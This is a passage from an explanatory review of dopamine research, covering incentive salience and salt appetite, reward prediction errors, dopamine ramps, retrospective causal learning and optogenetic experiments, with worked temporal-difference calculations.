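When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and both forms give the ordinary learned value. An appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it towards zero. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of sodium mainly affects cues for salt.

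If κ multiplies the learned reward, a sugar cue with a learned reward of 1.3 and no later reward has a motivational value of 2.6 when hunger raises κ to 2, and 0.26 when satiety lowers κ to 0.2. Multiplication does not work for the salt cue, a lever with a learned reward of −1.3. A κ of 5 would give −6.5 and make the lever more repulsive. The additive form gives −1.3 + log 5, or about 0.31 (using the natural logarithm), so the lever becomes attractive. The learned −1.3 stays in memory, so the lever can become unattractive again once sodium returns to normal.

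In a second test of the model, rats learned that one cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. With a sugar reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the cues have stored values of 0.9 and 1. Raising κ to 2 leaves the first cue at 0.9, because no reward follows it immediately, but doubles the second to 2. After training, the experimenters gave the rats amphetamine to activate or sensitise the dopamine system, and recorded from the ventral pallidum. The treatment selectively increased firing to the second cue, as the model predicts. Stored values should not have changed until the rats had learned about the sugar again under the drug.

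The modeller chooses between multiplication and addition according to whether the reward changes from bad to good, and the model does not derive κ from the amount of sodium in the body. The model therefore describes the reversal more than it explains how the brain produces it.

### Could a model-based learner do the same?

A rat that knows which taste each lever predicts could work out that the salt lever is now worth approaching. Robinson and Berridge accept part of this objection, agreeing that the rats must have remembered that the lever meant salt, since otherwise their need for salt could not have changed their response to that lever alone. They add that the effect was equally strong in rats that had been sign-trackers in earlier tests and rats that had been goal-trackers, which makes it harder to attribute sign-tracking to stored values alone.

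Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, note that an ordinary model-based learner would also fail if it looked up how good each outcome had been in the past, because the rats had only unpleasant memories of that intense saltiness. In several earlier experiments on incentive learning, rats that lacked sodium did not work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rat uses the cue to predict the salty taste itself, then works out the taste's value from its body's current state. They consider this a model-based form of Pavlovian learning.

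They also suggest two possible reasons why a cue's appeal can change at once in the salt experiment but persist in some devaluation experiments. A bodily need may affect the cue's appeal more directly than a learned aversion does. Alternatively, after long training the animal may expect something like "tasty food" rather than a particular food, so an aversion to one food no longer affects its response to the cue.

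Given this reply, the salt experiment still rules out a stored value as the source of the lever's pull, but not a calculated one, because a model that took the body's needs into account would also give the lever a positive value. Other researchers have built such models. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), for example, starts with a standard reinforcement learning agent and adds a drive that depends on how far the body is from its ideal state. Separating wanting from calculated value as well would require cases in which an animal or a person pursues something despite expecting little from it.

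### Addiction and the present state of the theory

Drug addiction may provide such cases. In 1993, Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated, intermittent use of addictive drugs can make the dopamine system react more strongly to drugs and their cues, a change called *sensitisation*. Sensitisation can last for months or years after drug use stops. If dopamine drives wanting and not liking, the urge to take the drug should grow even if the pleasure stays the same or declines. The theory concerns only people susceptible to sensitisation, and most people who try heroin, for example, do not become addicted.

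Robinson and Berridge's 2024 review describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They therefore pursued cocaine without reporting pleasure or a conscious preference for it. This result does not rule out every kind of learned value, because a value can guide choices without the person being aware of it.

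The main rival theory is that addicted people take drugs to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended and that some addictive drugs cause only mild withdrawal. They also suggest that withdrawal can make drug cues trigger stronger wanting.

According to the review, most neuroscientists who study emotion no longer believe that dopamine causes pleasure, although some prominent addiction researchers still describe low dopamine as a loss of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge are judging the reception of their own theory, but people's own reports, which don't require interpreting a rat's facial expressions, support the theory. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much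 of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about rewards.

The relation between wanting and learning is less settled. Heck and colleagues favour incentive salience over a pure prediction-error account, mainly because of the difference between sign-trackers and goal-trackers. They also discuss models that combine the two, in which dopamine prediction errors make a cue attractive. If these models are correct, a drug that blocks dopamine during training would interfere with both learning and wanting.

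## What recordings of dopamine neurons show

Recordings follow dopamine from moment to moment, so they can separate a rat's response to a cue from its response to the food that arrives seconds later. Drugs that block dopamine act for minutes or hours, which is too long to separate the two. Recordings are the main evidence that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, but they have also revealed signals that reward prediction errors do not explain.

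### Unexpected, expected and missing rewards

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from monkeys with the errors in temporal-difference learning. In one task, a light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and fruit juice followed. At the start of training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the firing fell well below its resting rate when the juice was due. Each response appeared in 55 to 80% of the neurons.

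The prediction-error equation gives the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the delay is short enough to ignore discounting.

| Event | Reward + new value − old value | Error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 + 0 − 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice after the light | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice after the light | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | Drop |

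The light still produces an error after training because the monkey can't predict when it will come on. If the juice is missing, firing drops at the moment when the juice was due. Nothing else happens at that moment, which shows that the brain also keeps track of time. The model accounts for this by giving each moment after the light its own value, although Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how the brain might do so.

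These results distinguish reward prediction error from the value of the reward. Juice is presumably worth as much to a trained monkey as to an untrained one, yet the neurons stop responding to it after training. The bursts also did not indicate which reward had arrived, because a morsel of apple and a drop of juice had the same effect. However, new objects caused bursts the first few times they appeared, even though they predicted no reward, which fits less well with a prediction error signal.

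The reward in the equation has to be its current value to the animal. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats fill up on either food or sucrose solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release in the accumbens fell for the reward they had just eaten, and after a meal of food it rose for sucrose. When the rats were hungry again, the original pattern returned. Like the salt-lever experiment, this suggests that the brain adjusts a reward's value to the body's state.

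Other recordings match the theory less closely. For years experimenters did not see the error move back step by step from the reward to the cue, as it does in the T-maze example, and they have since seen it only under certain conditions. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023, *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*) found that the dopamine response to reward in the accumbens of mice did not shrink significantly over 800 trials, even though the response to the cue grew steadily. They propose that dopamine controls how fast an animal learns from its actions. Goal-trackers are another exception, because their dopamine response stays with the food.

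### Dopamine ramps

Howe, Tierney and colleagues (2013), in *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards*, found that dopamine in the striatum rose gradually as rats moved through a T-maze towards a distant reward. This is unexpected if dopamine signals only prediction errors, because a well-trained rat already knows the value of every step and should have none on its way to the food. *Tamping Ramping* describes a similar rise in rats that had no maze to run. They could press a lever for sucrose at any time after a cue, and dopamine began to rise shortly before the press, even when they had waited more than five seconds.

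These *ramps* look like value, which in the T-maze climbs from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 as the rat approaches the food. They could also reflect motivation that builds up near the goal. One test of the value interpretation is to move the animal suddenly closer to the reward. If dopamine signals value, it should jump to a higher level and stay there. If it signals an error, which depends on the change in value, it should rise only briefly.

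*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter by the head of the laboratory that ran this test, describes the result. Mice travelled towards a reward in virtual reality, and the experimenters sometimes teleported them forwards or backwards. Dopamine in the accumbens rose briefly after a forward jump and fell briefly after a backward one. Longer forward jumps produced larger rises, and the ramp was steeper when the scene moved faster. This is good evidence that the ramp reflects changes in value, but it doesn't explain why there would be a prediction error when the mouse knows the route.

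One explanation changes the shape of the value curve. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, point out that errors will ramp if value is a convex function of closeness to the goal, meaning that it rises more and more steeply. Suppose the last four places on a route have values of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the errors on the three steps between them are:

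0.9 × 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.1

0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2

0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4

The value curve has to be steeper than ordinary discounting would make it, because that kind of discounting produces values such as 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which give errors of zero. Something must also keep the curve steep, because each positive error should raise the value of the preceding place until, with enough practice, the errors vanish. The explanation therefore works best if the brain calculates value from a distorted measure of distance that learning cannot fully correct.

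A newer model combines stored (model-free) values, V_TD, with inferred (model-based) values, V_MB. The prediction error becomes

δ = r + γV_NET(s′) − V_TD(s)

V_NET mixes stored and inferred value, in equal parts in the simulations. The inferred value affects the target that learning moves the stored value towards, but not the prediction that the error corrects.

Suppose a rat has just discovered the food in the T-maze. It can infer that the start, the junction and the left arm are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1, but its stored values are still zero. The mixed values of the junction and the arm are therefore 0.45 and 0.5. The error ramps up from 0.9 × 0.45 − 0 = 0.405 on the step to the junction to 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 on the step into the arm. These errors raise the stored values until they match the inferred ones, and then the ramp disappears. If the prediction also used the mixed values, both errors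 would be zero (0.405 − 0.405 and 0.45 − 0.45), and the rat's inferences could not train its stored values.

This model accounts for how ramps change with experience. In mice that ran between rewards at the two ends of a track, ramps appeared after the first few rewards, faded with long training and returned when the experimenters changed the rewards. In a maze with several routes to each goal, a reward made the ramp larger the next time the animal approached that goal, even by a different route, and a missing reward made it smaller. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would have updated the values of only the places the animal had just passed through.

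The model's main difficulty is that ramps can last long after an animal has mastered a task. Stored values may never catch up if rewards keep changing, but they should in a stable task. The model also doesn't specify how the brain infers values or how much weight it gives them. If the model is right, dopamine ramps are still prediction errors, but they depend on a world model, which a purely model-free learner lacks.

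### Learning backwards from the reward

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the dopamine signal, called *adjusted net contingency for causal relations* (ANCCR). In this model, the animal looks back after a reward or other important event and learns which cues came before it, rather than storing how much reward to expect after a cue. Dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn its cause.

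Looking backwards and looking forwards can give very different answers. Suppose a cue appears 100 times and food follows on 10 of those occasions, and the animal never gets food without the cue. The chance of food after the cue is only 10%, but the chance that the cue came before the food is 100%. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, explain how the animal can convert one into the other with Bayes' rule:

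P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

In this example, that is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1.

ANCCR has made some successful predictions about ramps. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* tested mice that heard a tone before each sucrose reward. As the model predicted, dopamine ramped only when the gaps between trials were short. The tone also had to change as the reward came closer. Ramps appeared on the first day after the experimenters shortened the gaps.

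Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed an experiment to distinguish ANCCR from temporal-difference learning. They first trained 30 mice with an odour, A, that was followed by water 75% of the time. One group then also received water without any warning odour, on trials that had previously been blank. Another group received the same amount of extra water, but always after a new odour, C. In both groups, the share of rewards that came after odour A fell from all to half, so the association measured backward from reward to odour A weakened equally.

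The two groups nevertheless behaved differently. Mice that received unannounced water licked less in anticipation after odour A, while those that received announced water licked as much as before. Satiety cannot explain the difference, because both groups received the same amount of water. The dopamine response to odour A fell sharply in the unannounced-water group. According to the paper's summary, it did not change in the announced-water group, but the detailed results show a small, statistically significant drop in the five mice recorded.

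In temporal-difference learning, the response to odour A depends on how much more reward is expected after the odour than during the wait before it. Unannounced water raises the expectation during the wait, so the odour adds less. The mice in that group did lick more between trials, as if expecting water. But whether the theory predicts a difference between the groups depends on how the modeller divides up the wait. A version that gives the wait no value predicts no drop in the odour response in either group, and one that assumes perfect timing predicts a drop in both. Qian and colleagues got a good fit with a different version, and this choice is less arbitrary because artificial networks trained with temporal-difference errors developed a similar representation of the wait.

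Jeong and colleagues reply that mice may treat odours A and C as similar because both precede water. Every reward in the second group would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would protect the response to odour A. With this assumption, ANCCR also fits the results. They also report a new experiment in which mice first learned that either of two tones could precede sucrose. One group then heard tone A without sucrose until they stopped licking. The other group did too, but with rewarded trials of tone B mixed in. After a period in which neither tone was rewarded, the experimenters restored the original arrangement. The first group started licking to tone A again within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of these mice never relearned. ANCCR predicts this difference because each reward that arrived without tone A weakened the memory linking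 tone A to sucrose.

Some prediction-error models can explain fast relearning by assuming that the animal treats the unrewarded period as a separate situation and keeps its old memory intact. To test this, the experimenters gave another group of mice all the unrewarded tone A trials before any rewarded tone B trials. When the tone B trials began, the mice had ignored tone A for more than two days. These mice also relearned slowly, although under these models the old memory should already have been protected.

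The dispute remains open. According to the Transmitter essay, ANCCR does not reproduce the brief responses to teleporting, and it needs arbitrary assumptions to explain why dopamine drops further when a more likely reward fails to arrive. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* (2023) found that a causal-learning model fitted dopamine in rats better than a standard reinforcement learning model, but Qian and colleagues would object that the standard model lacked a suitable representation of the wait. Researchers can fit either theory to results that seem to conflict with it by changing their assumptions about which cues or situations the animal perceives as the same, so a single contingency experiment is unlikely to settle the dispute.

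### Errors about neutral events

Both theories concern events that matter to the animal. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, asked whether dopamine also signals errors in predicting events that do not matter to it. Like many newer experiments, theirs measured light instead of recording spikes. They used a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine is present, and an optical fibre to collect the light.

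Fourteen rats first learned that cue A came before cue B and cue C before cue D, with no food involved. Each cue initially produced a dopamine peak in the accumbens and the inner part of the dorsal striatum. All the peaks shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine signalled novelty. But the peaks for the predictable cues, B and D, shrank faster and further than those for A and C. The rats did not visit the food port more during one cue than another, so they gave no sign of expecting food.

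The experimenters used two more groups of rats to test whether the prediction was responsible. When they reversed the order, so that B came before A and D before C, the responses to B and D recovered immediately. B and D were no newer than before, but nothing now predicted them. The response also returned when A came before D and C before B, so it depended on which cue the rat expected and not just on whether another cue had come first. The groups were small, with five rats in the reversal group and six in the swapped-cue group, but novelty alone does not easily explain either result.

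In the main experiment, the rats next learned that B led to food. Before the final test, the experimenters inactivated the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex in eight of the rats, and those rats responded about equally to A and C. The other six visited the food port more during A than during C, although neither cue had ever been paired with food. They must have combined what they had learned about A and B with what they had learned about B and food. An error signal for neutral events could help build this kind of knowledge, which model-based choice requires. Reward prediction errors cannot, because they are zero when nothing in the situation has value.

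### Errors about actions

Other dopamine signals concern what the animal does. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose after rewards and fell when an expected reward was missing. In the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and barely responded to reward.

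Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal in the tail as an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action the mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a tone predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.5, turning left produces an error of 0.5. After practice raises the prediction to 0.9, the same turn produces an error of 0.1.

The recordings fit this account in several ways:

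- The signal shrank as the mice learned, and changes in their speed and turning angle did not explain the decline.
- It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound.
- It grew when the experimenters replaced a familiar tone with white noise, although the mouse made the same turn.
- It did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

In the ventral striatum, the response to the cue changed in the opposite direction in the first three cases. It grew with learning and with repetition, and shrank for the unfamiliar noise.

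A learner that uses only action prediction errors repeats its past actions, whether or not they were rewarded. In simulations it never learned the task, because it started by choosing at random and kept doing so. When Greenstreet and colleagues added a second system that learned from reward prediction errors, the combination learned faster than the reward system alone. The reward system learned the correct turn, and repetition then strengthened it. This account resembles Kevin Miller and colleagues' theory of habit. It may also explain why a well-practised action can survive outcome devaluation, though Greenstreet and colleagues did not run a devaluation test on their mice.

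### Differences among dopamine neurons

The contrast between the two ends of the striatum is part of a wider pattern. Dudhabhate and Costa conclude that signals resembling reward prediction errors are clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, especially the accumbens. Many dopamine neurons elsewhere behave differently, which is consistent with the original figure of 55 to 80%.

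Even neurons that signal reward prediction errors may reflect rewards over different periods. Wei, Mohebi and Berke, in *A Spectrum of Time Horizons for Dopamine Signals*, found that this period was longest for dopamine in the ventral striatum, shorter in the inner dorsal striatum and shortest in the outer dorsal striatum. An animal could use this range to learn both quick movements and long searches for food. But another comparison of the same three areas in mice found similar activity in all of them, which ordinary temporal-difference errors could explain.

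Some neurons in the rat's ventral tegmental area show the opposite pattern, firing more when an expected reward is missing and less when an unexpected one arrives. In songbirds, the error can concern the bird's own performance. Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025) describe experiments that distorted what adult birds heard of their own song. Certain dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more after an undistorted one. A measurement that averages over many dopamine neurons can therefore mix several kinds of error.

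### Movement, motivation and the limits of recording

Animals move in anticipation of a reward, and this movement may explain the dopamine signal. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) measured how hard mice pushed forwards or backwards while their heads were held still. They found that separate groups of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area were active for each direction, whether or not the mouse could predict a reward. Variations in force and licking fully accounted for the effects of reward size, probability and omission on the neurons' activity, which other researchers attribute to prediction error. They conclude that these neurons adjust the vigour and direction of behaviour as it happens.

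This is a serious objection, because most experiments do not measure such small movements. But dopamine release does not always track behaviour. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, mice that received a reward on half of the trials licked less than half as fast after the cue as mice that always received one, yet the cue triggered about as much dopamine release in both groups. Two of the ten mice on the half-reward schedule never learned to lick in anticipation, but the cue came to trigger dopamine release in them too. The force account would have to attribute these responses to movements other than licking. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* favours a compromise, citing recordings in which dopamine activity was the sum of a prediction error and a signal related to starting a movement.

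A single dopamine measurement can also reflect both motivation and prediction error. Murray, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, measured dopamine at 37 sites in two monkeys that moved their eyes to a target for a large or small reward. The monkeys' performance went through good and bad spells lasting tens of trials. At most sites in the caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum, dopamine was higher during good spells. Removing the part of the signal that followed prediction error left this effect intact in 65 of the 69 recordings that showed it. Performance explained the caudate signal better than the rate of reward did, and dopamine matched future performance better than past performance. After a single success, by contrast, dopamine tended to be lower on the next trial, as a prediction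 error would be when expectations have risen.

Recordings can separate these signals when an experiment makes them change in different ways. Teleporting separates error from value, and so does fully predicted juice, because the error disappears while the juice keeps its value. An unexpected cue does not separate the signals. The animal expected almost nothing beforehand, so the prediction error is about as large as the cue's value, and the cue begins to attract the animal at the same moment. A burst of dopamine at that point fits all three interpretations.

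Identifying a burst of dopamine activity as a prediction error doesn't establish what the brain uses it for. The burst could change what the animal does next time, make it act more vigorously now, or do both. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue that it does both, so the same burst could teach a mouse about a cue and make it lick.

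## What happens when dopamine neurons are switched on or off

Experimenters test whether bursts of dopamine activity teach an animal anything by using optogenetics to create a burst where none would normally occur, or to suppress one. They test the animal again later with the laser off. If its behaviour still differs, changing the dopamine activity probably affected what the animal learned, because any immediate effect would have ended.

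### Blocking and unblocking

Animals do not always learn about a cue that is paired with a reward. Leon Kamin first showed this in rats in the 1960s. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then turns on a lamp with the tone, the rat learns little about the lamp, even though food follows it every time. Psychologists call this *blocking*.

Prediction errors explain blocking if cues that appear together contribute to a single prediction. Suppose the food is worth 1 and the rat has fully learned about the tone. When the lamp first joins the tone, the error at the food is

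δ = 1 − (V(tone) + V(lamp)) = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0

With no error, the lamp's value stays at zero. If the experimenter raises the reward to 1.5, the error becomes 0.5 and the rat learns about the lamp, an effect called *unblocking*.

In a blocking experiment, dopamine neurons respond little or not at all to the reward. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether an artificial burst of activity in these neurons would restore learning. Rats spent about two weeks learning that a sound meant sucrose was available at a port. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and a one-second train of laser pulses activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area each time sucrose arrived. The next day, the lamp came on without the sound, sucrose or stimulation.

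These rats spent more time in the port during the first lamp presentation than rats in either of two control groups. One group had neurons that did not respond to the laser, and the other received the stimulation between trials. The effect therefore depended on dopamine neurons firing at the time of the reward. It was clear on the first presentation, but the average over all three fell just short of statistical significance.

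Steinberg and colleagues also stimulated the neurons when a reward was worse than expected, an event that normally makes them fire less. When water replaced the sucrose, or nothing came at all, control rats soon lost interest in the sound. Rats that received stimulation when the sucrose was due went to the port more than controls did, and part of this difference remained the next day without stimulation. The stimulated rats still responded less than they had before the sucrose was withheld. The stimulation may not have fully cancelled the natural drop in firing, or other circuits may have suppressed the response.

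Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments by Chun Yun Chang and colleagues in which silencing dopamine neurons mimicked negative prediction errors. Brief pauses in firing turned a cue into a *conditioned inhibitor*, a signal that reward will not come, but prolonged pauses did not.

Silencing can also show whether the burst at a cue is an error or carries the cue's prediction of reward, which recordings leave open. In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) suppressed this burst in a blocking experiment. If the burst carried the prediction, the reward should have become surprising again and the rats should have learned about the added cue, but they still did not. The same silencing did stop rats from learning about a new cue that came before the familiar one, as expected if the burst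 is an error that teaches them about earlier events.

### Does stimulation act as an error or as a reward?

A larger reward also produces unblocking, so the laser might have worked by providing extra reward. Animals behave as if stimulation were rewarding. In *Dopamine builds and reveals reward-associated latent behavioral attractors*, mice in an open arena learned to run between three places where the experimenters activated their dopamine neurons. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) used stimulation paired with a sound as the only reward in a choice task, and this was enough to produce signals in the striatum that correlated with the value of each action.

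Steinberg and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. They gave rats two equally liked flavours of sucrose and stimulated dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, so the stimulation had not made the sucrose itself more valuable. The stimulation could still have been a separate reward that arrived at the same time.

Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, tested the two accounts against each other by giving the stimulation from the start. Rats first learned that cue A predicted food, with stimulation whenever the food arrived. The experimenters then added cue X and kept the food and stimulation the same. If food is worth 1 and stimulation is a reward worth 0.5, A should already predict the total of 1.5. The outcome is then no better than expected when X is added, so the rats should not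 learn about X. If stimulation instead acts as a prediction error, it signals that the outcome was better than expected no matter how often it has occurred, so the rats should learn about X.

They did learn about X. In the final test, they spent almost exactly as much time in the food port during X as during a control cue that blocking could not affect. The other three groups spent at least 10 percentage points less time there during X than during the control cue. One of these three groups had received stimulation along with the food that followed the control cue, but it responded to that cue no more than the other groups did, which again suggests that stimulation did not add to the food's value. The analysis included 36 rats across the four groups.

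In *Dopamine and learning*, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) discuss what appears to be the published version of this experiment. They conclude that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error, not simply by changing the perceived value of the reward.

That conclusion depends on how stimulation enters the equation. If the laser adds 0.5 to δ, the two accounts make the same prediction, because adding 0.5 to the error is the same as adding 0.5 to the reward. A's value would rise to 1.5, the total error would fall to zero, and the rats would not learn about X. The error account predicts learning only if the rat's expectations cannot cancel the burst of firing that the laser causes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against stimulation acting as an ordinary, predictable reward, but weaker evidence that an artificial burst works just like a natural error, which expectation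 does cancel.

Usypchuk and colleagues also accept that stimulation may act as a reward when an animal has to work for it. But an error signal could also explain why the animal works for it. If each burst raises the value of whatever a rat has just done, the rat will keep pressing a lever that produces bursts, even if they give it no pleasure.

### A circuit that computes the error

Animals can learn to predict stimulation to some extent. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) gave five mice an odour followed on most trials by stimulation of dopamine fibres in the accumbens, with no food or water. The stimulation was set to match the dopamine released by a drop of water. Over many sessions, the odour began to trigger dopamine release, the response to expected stimulation shrank, and dopamine dipped when the stimulation failed to arrive.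 The response to the odour and the dip were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Such a weak expectation could cancel only a small part of an artificial burst, which may be why Usypchuk and colleagues' rats continued to learn.

The training also changed the striatum, where neurons with D1 dopamine receptors responded more and more to the odour, while those with D2 receptors did not. The D1 neurons did not respond to the stimulation itself, so their activity resembled a prediction of reward.

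Campbell and colleagues then activated the D1 neurons directly in mice that had received no training. Suppose that the firing of these neurons represents value, and that the laser raises it from 0 to 1, holds it there and lets it fall back. With no reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the temporal-difference errors are:

| Moment | γ × new value − old value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Laser comes on | 0.9 × 1 − 0 | +0.9 |
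| Laser stays on | 0.9 × 1 − 1 | −0.1 |
| Laser goes off | 0.9 × 0 − 1 | −1 |

Dopamine followed this pattern, rising when the stimulation began, settling below its resting level while the stimulation continued, and falling sharply when it ended. Stronger stimulation had larger effects. When the stimulation gradually increased and then stopped, dopamine rose a little and then dropped steeply. When the stimulation began at full strength and gradually faded, dopamine rose sharply, then fell and stayed low.

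A circuit that detected only changes would have returned to the resting level instead of dropping below it. Discounting makes the error slightly negative when value stays constant, and the experimenters used the size of this effect to estimate the discount factor, γ. For dopamine neurons that project to the accumbens, the estimate was 0.53 per second, meaning that a reward loses about half its value for each second of delay. One earlier study of mice found 0.56, but another found about 0.9.

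D1 neurons inhibit the cells they contact, so it is surprising that they can excite dopamine neurons. Campbell and colleagues suggest that D1 neurons first inhibit other inhibitory neurons, which lets the dopamine neurons fire more, and that a slower inhibitory effect follows. The balance between these effects would set how strongly the animal discounts future rewards.

The same part of the accumbens also contributes to prediction errors about natural rewards. When the experimenters silenced it with a drug in trained mice, dopamine neurons responded less to an odour that predicted water and much more to the expected water, but their response to unexpected water did not change. This is what should happen if the region supplies the expectation that the brain subtracts from the reward.

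These results show that the wiring can turn a value-like signal into an error without having to learn how. They do not explain how the brain assigns value, as Nathaniel Daw of Princeton University points out in Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*. Mesa also interviewed Kauê Costa, who would like to see whether the stimulation changes an animal's choices and adds that other brain regions may have contributed because the mice were awake. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, the theory of learning backwards from rewards, told Mesa that the findings do not rule out his theory because ANCCR also involves comparing current and previous states.

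### Learning what comes next without learning value

The errors in this circuit concern value, but dopamine can also help a rat learn that one event follows another, even when neither has value. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues showed this in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) by applying the blocking procedure to cues unrelated to food.

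The rats first learned that a visual cue, A, came before a sound, X. A second sound, C, then joined A, and X still followed. The rats should have learned little about C, because A already predicted X. On these trials the experimenters used a laser to stimulate dopamine neurons for one second as X began. On other trials a third sound, D, joined A, and the stimulation came two to three minutes after X ended. Afterwards the rats learned that X led to food. Eight of the 16 rats had neurons that responded to the laser.

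When the experimenters later played C and D without food, those eight rats, unlike the other eight, spent more time in the food port during C than during D. The stimulation had apparently caused them to learn that C led to X, which they could combine with their later discovery that X led to food.

Another test, *conditioned reinforcement*, measured whether C had acquired value of its own. In this test, pressing a lever turns on a cue but never delivers food, so the animal presses only if the cue itself has become worth working for. The rats pressed little for either C or D, and no more for C than for D. They pressed more for X, so the test could detect a cue with value. Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts that the burst would raise the value of C, because C came just before it.

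The two tests can disagree because they measure different kinds of knowledge. Making the food undesirable reduces visits to the port, so those visits reflect an expectation of that food. The same change does not normally reduce pressing for a cue in a conditioned reinforcement test.

One objection is that C was paired with stimulation on only eight trials, too few for it to gain value. Sharpe and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which learning a sequence and acquiring value should have opposite effects. If rats hear sounds A and B paired a moderate number of times, and then learn that B leads to food, they go to the food port when they hear A. If A and B are paired many more times, the rats don't go to the port when they hear A, perhaps because they come to treat B after A as different from B alone. Stimulation that strengthens the link between A and B should therefore reduce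 visits to the port during A, whereas stimulation that gives A value should increase them.

The experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons in 14 rats during 12 pairings of A and B. The stimulated rats did not visit the port more during A than during a control cue, although 14 control rats did. The stimulated rats also did not press a lever to hear A. Disrupted learning could explain the reduced visits, but not why stimulation improved learning in the first experiment. The results fit Costa and colleagues' recordings, in which dopamine responded to errors in predicting neutral cues.

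It is harder to show that C had no value than to show that the rats learned, particularly with groups of eight and 14 rats. The rats in the first experiment also pressed a lever to stimulate the same dopamine neurons, so stimulating them could reinforce an action even though it did not make C worth working for.

### Dopamine and the memory of a reward

If dopamine can strengthen knowledge of what a cue predicts, it should also be able to make a reward seem worse. Fry, Russell and colleagues tested this in *Devaluing memories of reward* (2025), using a variation on outcome devaluation. Sixteen times, mice heard a sound and then received sucrose. The experimenters then played the sound without the sucrose and made the mice ill with lithium chloride. When the mice next drank sucrose, the pattern of their licking suggested that they liked it less, although they had never been ill after drinking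 it. Apparently, the sound had reminded the mice of the sucrose, and they had associated that memory with the illness.

Stimulating dopamine neurons during the sound, just before the illness, further reduced how much the mice later liked the sucrose. A drug that blocks D2 receptors prevented this extra effect. The sound normally loses its ability to devalue the sucrose after the two have been paired 64 times, but stimulation restored that ability.

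Silencing the dopamine neurons before the sound and the illness had the opposite effect. These mice later drank more sucrose than mice that went through the same procedure with working dopamine neurons. Their intake did not differ significantly from that of mice that had never become ill, although their licking suggested slightly less enjoyment.

These results are hard to explain if a dopamine burst only adds value to whatever came before it, because more dopamine should then have made the sucrose more attractive or had no effect. Fry and colleagues suggest that dopamine helps the brain represent the sensory features of a predicted reward, such as its taste. The results do not show that dopamine directly controls "liking", because the stimulation happened when no sucrose was present. They also do not show that every taste aversion needs dopamine. Berridge and Robinson's rats had lost most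 of their dopamine but still learned to dislike a drink when they tasted it before becoming ill. Dopamine may matter more when the animal has to rely on a memory of the taste.

### Cues that attract and cues that energise

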